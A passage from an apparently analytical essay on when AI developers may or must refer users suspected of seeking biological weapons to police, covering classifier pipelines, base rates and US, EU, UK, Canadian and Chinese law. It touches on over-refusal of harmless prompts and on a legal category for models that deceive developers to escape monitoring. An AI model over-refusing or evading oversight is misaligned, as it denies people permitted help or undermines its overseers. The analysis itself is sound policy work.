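An ability rule would place different demands on different organisations or people behind a model, even if the user in the worked case asked the same questions.

| Actor | What it can see | What proportionality would ask |
|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory with biosecurity staff | The conversations, account details and similar questions from other users | A prompt expert assessment, followed by a referral or a recorded reason for not making one |
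| A small company building on the laboratory's model | Its own customer's identity and conversations | To stop the service if the danger looks serious, and to alert the laboratory or the police |
| A publisher of downloadable weights | Nothing, unless someone tells it | Nothing about this user before it receives a report |
| An individual employee | The file, and whatever the employer's systems show | To read it carefully, record honest doubts and pass it to someone better qualified |

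The laboratory's expertise should improve its decisions, but it need not lead to more referrals. A biologist may recognise the questions as an ordinary doctoral project, where a general moderator would see only alarming words. The laboratory might therefore report fewer harmless students than a company with no experts. If it had a biologist available, it would have little excuse for leaving the file with a general moderator.

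The laboratory and the small company may each hold only part of the relevant knowledge. The laboratory understands the questions but may see only a business account, not the person who wrote them. The small company knows the customer's name but cannot judge the science. On Lange's account, duties follow control, and companies that share control share the duties. Each could still assume that the other had dealt with the matter. Krook calls this the "many hands" problem, in which an organisation produces a bad outcome and no individual is clearly responsible. The two companies could reduce the risk by agreeing in their contract who contacts the police. Until they do, the Finnish minimum is a sensible guide, and the small company should alert someone who can do more.

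Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer. The publisher cannot see what these users ask or stop the model from answering. Hefendehl explains that German law requires only what is physically possible, so a person walking in Freiburg has no duty to rescue someone who falls into the Rhine in Mannheim. The publisher is in the same position as the walker unless someone sends it the conversations, which it could then at least forward to the police.

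A duty based on the ability to intervene therefore requires the least of the publisher that gave up the most control. The publisher had a choice earlier, when it decided what to test, which dangerous knowledge to remove and whether to release the weights. Any duty would have to apply at that stage, just as Finnish law imposes duties on a building's owner before there is a fire. Lange leaves open whether fiduciary duties would bind the original developer, the person running the model, or neither.

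The employee's duty depends on the job as well as on personal skill. A contractor with four minutes for each file cannot do as much as a biologist with a free afternoon, but both can pass the file on. How they describe it also matters. The operator in Plzeň pointed out that a shift supervisor had been responsible for dispatching crews, and Krajský soud v Plzni answered that the supervisor relied on the operator's classification. Similarly, a reviewer who marks a file as harmless without reading it may hide it from everyone with the authority to act.

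An employee is in the hardest position when managers have read the file and decided not to refer it. The employee could still phone the police, but might lose their job and be sued for breach of confidence. It would be unreasonable to demand this in the worked case, where even the experts might disagree. But if the user had named a railway station and a date, the employee would need no expertise to understand the danger, and the risk of losing a job would be a poor reason to keep quiet.

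## How much can a developer know about a user who seeks a biological weapon?

In the worked case, the developer has three weeks of questions, the user's sign-up details, and its staff's opinion of what the questions mean. Even if it knows a great deal about what the user is asking, it may know almost nothing about why. A named railway station and a date would convince almost any reviewer that the user was planning an attack, but the case includes neither.

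### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the automatic stages. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, first checks whether each conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the response with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if it belongs in a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns of activity inside the model and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs.

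A virologist with an ordinary job will set off the subject classifier every working day. Even a block reflects only what the answer would have contained, and the user may have had an excellent reason for asking.

The user's history matters more at the next stage. OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause severe harm would need repeated, tailored help with many different problems, so it worries more about a user who persists than about one bad answer. When its systems block a biological answer, OpenAI starts an automated review and brings in staff if necessary. A developer would probably detect the worked case at this stage, because none of the user's questions is damning alone. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to work in a stricter mode that declines a wider range of questions with both good and bad uses. A developer can therefore give a suspicious user less help without closing the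 account or telling anyone.

The file then goes to OpenAI's human reviewers, who have limited access to user information. OpenAI asks them to consider the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or escalate. Staff investigate a small number of cases further and rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases of possible violence, but those experts would be little help with a question about virology.

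Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several biological cases and their outcomes. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus. The application presented the scientists as civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, the combination of virus research and concealed military involvement worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate. They found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

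Anthropic learned far more from the investigation than from the flag. Its decision was also easier than the reviewer's in the worked case, because the users had broken its rules on where people may use the service. In two other cases, which concerned toxins, it banned the accounts for that reason. A ban on these grounds doesn't require anyone to decide what the research was for. If the subscriber in the worked case lives in a permitted country and has paid the bill, the reviewer has no similar way to avoid that decision.

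### What a current model could add

The reviewer's concern should also depend on how much the model could help. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. When it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said the biology skills of its most capable class of models posed a "substantial risk of uplift", where "uplift" means the extra ability a malicious user would gain from the model.

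Anthropic and OpenAI already assume that some of their models pose a real risk when used by people with less training. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "High" in biology and chemistry, a level for models that could meaningfully help novices with known threats. Its next level, "Critical", is for models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process without human intervention.

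The High rating is based largely on four written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. On 322 virology questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, while 36 expert virologists averaged 22%. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests, although one pass depends on counting its refusals as correct answers. On the fourth, which covers mistakes in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says that studies in real laboratories could change its conclusion. It calls the rating precautionary, which seems right, because written tests do not prove that a beginner could carry out the model's advice.

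Pearl was less alarmed in July 2026, judging that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. The comparison works for facts but less well for troubleshooting, because a reader whose experiment has failed cannot ask a book what went wrong. The Wall Street Journal report that Pearl was discussing also gives some reason for concern. According to The Decoder's account of it, some ChatGPT users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow.

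The position for experts is less certain. GPT-6 Astra stayed below the thresholds on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical capability, which require models to predict, for example, how a change to a protein affects its function. MCNAIR, reviewing Anthropic's equivalent judgment about Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new tests with outside groups and to let others assess the risk independently. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that testing either alone would not reveal.

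A reviewer in 2026 therefore cannot dismiss a case by arguing that the model is too weak to matter. A user who asks basic questions may be the kind of novice the companies think their models could help.

### Why intent is hard to read

Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same information can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. A student may need it for an exam, and a novelist for a plot. Safety testers, who check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, write much the same things as an attacker would. None of these users has any reason to tell a chatbot why they are asking.

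Anthropic observes that people who openly state that they want to cause harm are often unsophisticated, because a more capable person would know that the company was looking. A system that flags only users who declare their intent would therefore tend to find those least able to carry out an attack. Even an honest answer from a user might not reveal the purpose of the work, because the user may not know it. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

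The developer may not know who is asking, either. Most services do not check a subscriber's profession, and the name on an account can be false. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so what looked like one user's alarming conversations came from many people. In the worked case, a reviewer should make sure that one person wrote all three weeks of questions before judging them together.

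Still, users sometimes reveal more than they mean to. One bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic's investigators inferred from the labels on the researcher's data that the group probably had physical access to samples of the virus. A similar clue would change the worked case considerably, since the reviewer has so far found no sign of anything outside the chat. Yet Anthropic did not accuse the bird flu researcher, or any of the other scientists in its five biological cases, of intending harm. It also estimated that its models gave this researcher "primarily clerical" help, partly because its classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models.

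In the toxin cases, by contrast, the classifiers let most of the work through. Anthropic says it designed them that way because they are meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could be catastrophic. The toxin researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such technical areas, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through programmes for trusted users.

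OpenAI already has such a programme for eligible life-science organisations. It checks who they are, gives them some assistance that it withholds from everyone else, and continues to monitor them. Verification gives a developer better evidence of identity than inferring it from what a user writes. But it cannot exclude a qualified scientist who intends harm, and OpenAI includes insiders among the threats it plans for.

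Developers can also cause gaps in their own monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover the access used by roughly 50,000 people who were giving feedback on its models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, who were presumably safer than the general public, but nobody can count suspicious conversations that no system examined.

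### The published figures

The most precise error rates are for refusals. In OpenAI's biology test, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones. It handled 97.8% of harmless prompts without refusing unnecessarily, which means it wrongly refused about one in 45. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly better at 98.9%. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that its safeguards sometimes caught benign requests and were stricter than it would like. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, because the executives did not want to block health researchers.

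One mistake in 45 is a nuisance when it leads to a refusal, but would be intolerable if it led to a police visit. The test also measures how the model responds to chosen prompts, so it doesn't show how often reviewers misjudge people.

Much less data is available on referrals. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny points out in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) that the company gave no breakdown, so anywhere from none to most of the referrals could have been biological cases. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that there was also no baseline for comparison. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be most useful if it gave the number of flags,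 how many a person read, and how many referrals the police found justified.

These referrals are rare compared with reports of suspected child exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, more than 300 times the quarterly number of referrals. American law requires those reports, and software can check an uploaded image against a database of known illegal ones, but no similar database exists for checking a user's intentions.

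A count published by Anthropic suggests that a search for biological misuse turns up mostly harmless work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic had chosen where to look, so a search of all its users would presumably find an even larger share of harmless work.

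### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate system will mostly flag harmless people if the people it is looking for are rare enough. In a hypothetical example, a service has 500 million users, five of whom are pursuing a biological weapon. Its classifier flags 90% of the people pursuing a weapon and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everyone else. Human reviewers then clear 99% of the false flags and keep 90% of the true ones.

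| Stage | Real pursuers | Harmless users | Share of cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 5 | About 500 million | 0.000001% |
| After the classifier | 4.5 | About 5,000 | 0.09% |
| After human review | About 4 | About 50 | 7.5% |

The classifier in this example is extremely good, since a flag makes a user about 90,000 times more likely to be a real pursuer. But fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. A user flagged by both the classifier and a trained reviewer still has a more than 92% chance of being harmless. Together, the two stages also miss about one of the five real pursuers.

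The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. With 50 real pursuers instead of five, about 45% of the reviewed cases would be real. With five pursuers and a classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 10,000, the figure would be 0.8%. The most generous assumption is probably that reviewers would clear 99% of the harmless users flagged. That would be difficult, because a good classifier's false positives will include many working virologists, whose conversations resemble a weapons project much more closely than the average user's do.

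Checking identities in advance could help a lot. If a trusted-user programme removed nine-tenths of the false flags and none of the true ones, reviewers would be left with about five harmless people and four who were seeking a biological weapon.

### What a 7.5% chance justifies

A reviewer who believes that a user is probably harmless can still have good reason to act. Whether a response is worthwhile depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be, how much the response would reduce that risk, and how much it would burden the harmless people who receive it.

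To apply this to referrals, suppose in the same example that one real pursuer in a hundred would succeed if nobody intervened, that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, and that a referral would prevent half of such attacks. Referring all 54 reviewed users would save about 20 lives on average and result in about 50 mistaken referrals. Many people would accept that if a mistaken referral meant a polite conversation with a police officer, but far fewer would if it meant an armed search at dawn and a suspicion that stayed on file for years.

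The average is a little misleading, though, because it combines a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe with a 98% chance of preventing nothing. Even if its policy was right, the developer would nearly always have 50 unhappy users and no visible benefit.

The case for referral depends heavily on the severity of the feared attack. If it would kill one person instead of 1,000, the same 54 referrals would save 0.02 lives on average, which would hardly justify them. The real difference is smaller, because a lone poisoner is more likely to succeed than someone attempting a biological weapon. But severity cannot justify everything, since someone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can make almost any intrusion look worthwhile, including a police visit to all 5,000 people whom the classifier flagged. In the example, skipping human review would save about two more lives on average but add 4,950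 mistaken referrals. Even that small gain assumes that the police could investigate a hundred times as many people equally well.

A sensible reviewer would therefore match the response to the strength of the evidence. After an automatic flag, the chance that the user seeks a weapon is 0.09%, which justifies blocking the answer and having someone read the file. Neither step does much harm to a student flagged by mistake. A 7.5% chance justifies pausing the dangerous part of the service, preserving the records and quickly getting a biologist's opinion.

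If the biologist cleared 40 of the 50 harmless users and wrongly cleared 10% of the real pursuers, about 27% of the remaining users would be real pursuers, and a referral would be much easier to defend. But each extra check takes time and wrongly clears some real pursuers, so the developer eventually has to stop checking and decide whether to refer.

If the specialist cannot clear the user, the severity of a possible attack supports a referral even when the user is probably harmless. The referral should go to an authority that can make discreet inquiries. The police can find out in an afternoon whether someone has a supervisor and a laboratory. The developer should also state plainly how uncertain it is, because an officer who reads only that an AI company has identified a bioweapons suspect may reasonably assume that the company is sure.

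A reviewer can thus have good reason to call the police without the knowledge that Finland's non-reporting offence requires.

### A threat to shoot named people

Suppose a different user writes that he has a gun and will shoot two named colleagues when they arrive at work tomorrow. The reviewer needs no scientific training to understand the threat. The user has stated an intention, identified the victims and given a time, so OpenAI's test of an imminent and credible risk fits well.

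Many such messages will be jokes, fiction or passing anger, and possibly no more than 7.5% are serious, as in the biological example. The right response still differs from that example, because the shooting could happen before a specialist replies, so the reviewer can't spend a week improving the estimate. The police can also do something obvious straight away, which is to find the user and warn the colleagues. A mistaken referral still harms someone who was only venting, but that person did write the threat, whereas the student in the worked case only asked questions about a legitimate subject.

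A biological weapon project, by contrast, may take months, so the developer has time to consult a biologist or ask the user for an explanation, and a few days' delay will usually do little harm. But without a deadline, the reviewer can easily keep putting off the decision. Setting a date for a second review would help, as would a rule that the reviewer must send the file straight to someone senior at any sign of physical materials.

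The difference is smaller in practice because people who plan shootings do not always announce them. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about violence in which the danger becomes clear only when the messages are read together. A user who asks over several evenings about past attacks, building entrances and police response times presents a reviewer with much the same problem as the worked case, but the reviewer may have days to solve it instead of months.

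## What does present law require or allow when misuse is detected?

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, the law mostly lets the developer decide whether to make the referral in the worked case. China requires developers to report users who break the law. The European Union may also require reports, depending on whether a chatbot counts as a "hosting service". AI-specific laws add little, because they mostly require companies to report incidents that have already hurt somebody.

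### The American emergency exception

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages that people leave with a service provider. Section 2702, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), forbids the companies it covers from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone, or giving their account records to a government body. Of the section's exceptions, 2702(b)(8) matters most to the reviewer. Under it, a company "may divulge" contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

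In 2002 Congress made this exception easier to use. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief in an "immediate danger", but the amended version required only a good-faith belief in a danger that need not be immediate. Federal law therefore lets a developer act earlier than OpenAI's own threshold does, because that threshold requires an imminent risk.

The worked case may still not qualify. The reviewer must believe that disclosure cannot wait, but need not think the user is probably an attacker, because a danger can be an emergency before anyone is sure of it, as when someone smells gas. A developer that takes two weeks to get a biologist's opinion will find it hard to argue that it held this belief on the first day, though it could argue that the emergency began when the biologist failed to clear the user.

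The other exceptions fit badly. One lets a company give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a reviewer who opens a flagged file does so on purpose. Another lets a company disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, which a biological attack on strangers does not obviously threaten. A third requires the user's lawful consent. A developer could argue that the user consented by accepting terms that mention referrals, but a court would have to decide whether accepting terms that few people read is enough.

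A developer that uses the emergency exception properly is largely protected from lawsuits. Section 2703(e) of the U.S. Code bars suits against a provider for giving information in accordance with a "statutory authorization", a phrase that Congress also added in 2002. Users can sue over disclosures that break the rules, but providers have a good-faith defence, according to the slides for Stanford's CS152 course. A harmless student whose flat the police had searched would thus have to show that the developer did not honestly believe there was an emergency. The Act does not penalise a developer for choosing not to disclose.

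The Act also requires the Attorney General to tell Congress each year how many accounts the Department of Justice received emergency disclosures about, and to summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases that the department closed without charges. These summaries give some evidence of mistaken disclosures, but a closed case does not prove that the user was harmless, and the figures exclude disclosures to local police.

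### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Act was written for email and data processing. It covers "electronic communication services", which let people send and receive messages, and "remote computing services", which offer the public computer storage or processing.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that chatbots probably fall into at least one of these categories. She argues that typing to a chatbot can count as communication even though no person is at the other end, because courts have treated visits to websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Courts have also treated search queries and information entered in online forms as the contents of communications, and she sees no reason to treat prompts differently. She applies the same reasoning to the model's replies.

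Federal investigators seem to agree. When a Homeland Security agent in Maine applied for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, the agent cited the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied a template for email warrants, and the agent never specified which of the Act's two categories of service OpenAI fell into. The FBI also obtained a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but it is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. Lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought many chatbots were likely to fall into both categories.

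The definition of protected contents may not cover users' conversations with an AI model. The rule for remote computing services protects material only if a company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. A developer that trains new models on its users' conversations may have that authority. The rule for communication services protects messages in "electronic storage". Congress defined that term with temporary copies and backups in mind, and a permanent chat history is arguably neither.

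If the Act does not cover a conversation, the developer can disclose it without an emergency but loses the protection of section 2703(e). The user could sue for breach of the developer's privacy promises or under state law. A cautious developer would act as though the Act applied, since a disclosure that meets the emergency test is easier to defend whether or not it does.

### Whom an American developer may tell

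Section 2711 defines a governmental entity as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a political subdivision of a state, so the emergency exception does not mention foreign police. NSICOP, a committee of Canadian parliamentarians that reviews national security, likewise states in *Lawful Access Challenges* that American companies may not disclose the contents of communications to foreign authorities without an order served through the American courts.

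This matters for a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the user lived in British Columbia. On a literal reading, an American developer worried about a Canadian user should send the conversations to the FBI and rely on it to contact the Canadian police, or else rely on the user's consent. Under the emergency clause of OpenAI's (2025) law enforcement policy, its American and Irish companies may disclose user data to law enforcement or government agencies to prevent death or serious injury, and the clause does not distinguish between American and foreign agencies.

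Possible victims are not governmental entities either. If a user tells a chatbot that he will kill a named colleague, the Act does not clearly allow the developer to warn the colleague. Paraphrasing the threat may not help, because the Act defines contents to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message. A state that copied the Tarasoff rule and required AI companies to warn victims directly could therefore put those companies in conflict with federal law. A duty to tell the police would avoid most of that conflict.

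The rules are looser for account records, which a company may give to anyone except a government body. One developer could apparently tell another which email address it had banned, but not quote the conversations that led to the ban.

The reviewer can preserve the file without relying on any exception, because keeping records does not disclose them. Once the police know about a user, they can require the company to preserve the records it has for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and they can renew the request for another 90 days.

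### The duty to report child abuse material

Federal law requires technology companies to report one kind of crime, the sexual exploitation of children. Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, says that a provider must report apparent offences involving child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of the facts. The report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit, which passes it to the police. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to the offences that companies must report, and extended how long they must keep the reported material from 90 days to one year.

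A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the limits rise to $1 million and $850,000. A provider that does report has broad immunity from lawsuits and prosecution, but loses it if it engages in intentional or reckless misconduct.

Section 2258A does not require providers to report planned crimes, although people who want developers to report planned violence often cite it as a model. When the facts indicate only that someone may be planning or about to commit an offence, the provider "may" report it. A summary of the 2024 bill on Tech Policy Press describes a change that would have made these reports compulsory, but the code still contains the word "may". Even for crimes against children, then, Congress has let providers decide whether to report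 an offence that has not yet happened. A version of section 2258A for biological misuse with the same structure would let the reviewer in the worked case decide whether to report, and would require the developer to report only once a crime had apparently taken place.

Under Section 2258A(f) of the U.S. Code, the section's duty to report does not require a provider to monitor users or their communications, or to search for the facts that would trigger a report, so a company that never searches has little to report.

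California's law on companion chatbots, which The New Republic mentions, requires protocols against content that encourages self-harm. These protocols concern danger to the user, and the law does not extend the duty to planned violence.

### Refusing answers and closing accounts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. When Semafor reported on a suicide lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2025, it was still unsettled whether the law also protects chatbot makers from liability for their models' output. A less well-known part, section 230(c)(2), protects providers that voluntarily and in good faith restrict access to material they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

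A developer could probably use the protection in section 230(c)(2) even if it could not use the rest of section 230. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, the appeals court noted that companies that helped develop content could still rely on (c)(2) when they restricted it. Instructions for a biological weapon are plainly objectionable. If the reviewer blocked the user's questions about pathogens or suspended the account, a lawsuit from a student who lost access before an exam would therefore face a serious obstacle.

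Section 230 protects companies that restrict access to material but does not require them to do so. The protection does not cover a referral to the police, because a referral does not restrict access. Section 230 also leaves federal communications privacy law intact, so a company cannot use it to excuse a disclosure that the Stored Communications Act forbids.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which covers only very large models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law counts four kinds of event:

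- Someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.
- The developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

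A catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will give expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The worked case is close to this, but the law requires developers to report only the harm that results from such a risk. The developer therefore has no incident to report if the user has only asked questions, or even if the police find a half-built weapon in the user's flat. The only event on the list that does not require harm concerns a deceptive model, and any deception in the worked case is by the user.

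SB 53 also requires developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. A developer might have to report under it after a first attack, if the attacker had more of the pathogen.

The law could also affect referrals indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The state could therefore enforce a promise to refer suspected weapon makers to the police, but only if the developer had chosen to include one in its framework.

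SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. This might help a reviewer whose managers had refused to report a user, but the danger must come from the developer's activities. A court would have to decide whether serving a dangerous user counts as such an activity.

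From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted unauthorised use of a model as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. That might have covered a subscriber who broke the terms of service, although "unauthorised use" more naturally describes someone who gains access without permission. After negotiations with the governor, New York adopted definitions close to California's, so its law does not cover an attempt that causes no harm either.

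The federal government has tried to discourage such state laws. In March 2026, The New Republic described executive orders aimed at stopping states from passing their own AI rules, and a national framework that consisted only of voluntary recommendations. An executive order can tell federal agencies to sue a state or withhold money from it, but it cannot repeal the state's statute. For federal law to displace state law, known as pre-emption, normally requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with an existing federal law. The dispute matters little for the reviewer, since the laws on disclosure, child abuse reports and moderation are already federal.

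### Is a chatbot a hosting service in the European Union?

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024, is the closest thing in Western law to a duty to report the user in the worked case. It covers past and present crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, as well as those "likely to take place". When a hosting service learns of information that raises a suspicion of such a crime, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which state that is, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

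Article 18 applies on suspicion, which is much less than the knowledge that Finland's non-reporting offence requires, and it does not require the danger to be imminent. A reviewer who has read three weeks of conversations and seriously suspects that the user will try to make a weapon would probably have to report it. The duty is less clear for a reviewer who thinks the user is most likely a student but cannot rule out something worse, because the suspicion must be that a crime is *likely*. Given the 7.5% figure in the earlier example, a company could argue that it suspected a possible crime, not a likely one.

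All this depends on whether the developer provides a hosting service, which the Act defines as storing information provided by a user at the user's request. There are reasonable arguments on both sides. A chatbot keeps old conversations so that the user can return to them, and often stores uploaded files. The user also provides the prompts, which are what worry the reviewer. But the model generates the replies, and a user who asks a question wants an answer more than storage. A service that deleted every conversation as soon as it ended would have a much stronger claim to fall outside the definition than one that saved them all.

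Classifying a chatbot as a search engine would not bring it under Article 18, which binds only hosting services. One product could also combine several services, so Article 18 might cover saved files and chat histories but not a temporary conversation. The argument that a chatbot is a hosting service is about as strong as it could be in the worked case, where the developer has kept three weeks of chats.

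If Article 18 does apply, a company that breaches it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The duty to report begins only once the company is aware of the information, and Article 8 prohibits member states from imposing a general obligation to monitor. Under the Act's preamble, Article 18 gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals. Like the American law on child abuse material, Article 18 requires companies to report without requiring them to search, but it extends the reporting duty to crimes that have not yet happened.

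### The AI Act and data protection

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents mostly does not cover detected misuse. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health or certain other damage. The worked case does not qualify, because an unsuccessful search for a weapon has led to none of these. Even if an incident did qualify, the AI Office would need to know what had gone wrong with the model rather than who the user is.

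*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives misuse relatively little attention, though the accompanying code of practice demands extensive measures to prevent it. The code is voluntary. A developer that signs it has reason to build classifiers and test its safeguards, but neither step involves a referral. The Act's separate incident duties for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in education or the courts, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they would probably not cover most general chatbots.

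National criminal law still applies as a fallback. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire* (2025), Belgium replied that its general rules apply to AI for now and that it knew of no Belgian cases or investigations about crimes that AI had committed or made easier. A prosecutor would therefore have to use the general offences of failing to help, which raise difficulties about present danger and knowledge.

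A developer that makes a referral without a legal duty to do so still needs a legal ground under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The most likely ground is the developer's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's rights. The regulation's preamble says that a company has a legitimate interest in pointing out possible criminal acts or threats to public security and passing the data to a competent authority in individual cases. The reviewer's file fits that description well, but automatically forwarding every flagged conversation would not, because no one would have considered any individual case.

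Another ground covers processing necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", essentially their life. It fits the case of the man who has threatened to shoot two colleagues tomorrow better than the worked case. If Article 18 applies, the developer can rely on a simpler ground, because the regulation allows processing that a legal obligation requires. Classifying chatbots as hosting services would therefore impose a duty on developers but also reduce their uncertainty about whether they may disclose.

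### Permission in the United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom kept most of the EU's data protection rules after leaving, but has since made disclosures about crime easier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced "recognised legitimate interests", which include detecting, investigating or preventing crime. A company that relies on one of these interests must still show the disclosure is necessary, but no longer has to weigh it against the user's interests. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets a company withhold the fact of the disclosure from the user if telling them would be likely to prejudice an investigation.

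These rules permit the reviewer to refer a case to the police but do not require it. A developer in London could refer the worked case if it had a sensible reason to think the police needed the file. The separate duty to disclose information about terrorism probably does not apply while the user's motive is unknown.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, offers three routes that a developer might use without the user's consent:

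1. It may tell a government institution, on its own initiative, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit.
2. It may tell a government institution if it suspects that the information relates to national security or the defence of Canada.
3. It may tell anyone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. It must then inform the user in writing without delay.

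The second route suits the worked case best because a biological weapon, unlike most planned murders, is a national security matter, and this route requires only suspicion. The first would require the reviewer to have reasonable grounds to believe that a crime was about to happen, and three weeks of ambiguous questions may not provide them. Only the third would clearly let a developer warn a possible victim, but a dangerous user would also learn that someone had reported them. A company dealing with a violent person would much prefer the first route, if it had the evidence.

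Reporting a user to the police can be lawful under Canadian law but legally doubtful under American law. If a user in Vancouver uses an American developer's model, Canadian law may let the developer tell the Canadian police what the user wrote, but the literal text of the Stored Communications Act directs the disclosure to an American agency. Bill C-34 and other proposals would add obligations on top of the Canadian permission, but would not by themselves change the American statute.

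### China's duty to report users

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to those that only develop it or use it internally. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, correct the model and report to the competent authorities. If the provider discovers someone using the service for illegal activity, it must take measures such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service. It must also keep the records and make a report.

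That second rule includes nearly all the responses open to the reviewer in the worked case. A Chinese provider can choose between a warning and a ban, but must preserve the file and report the user.

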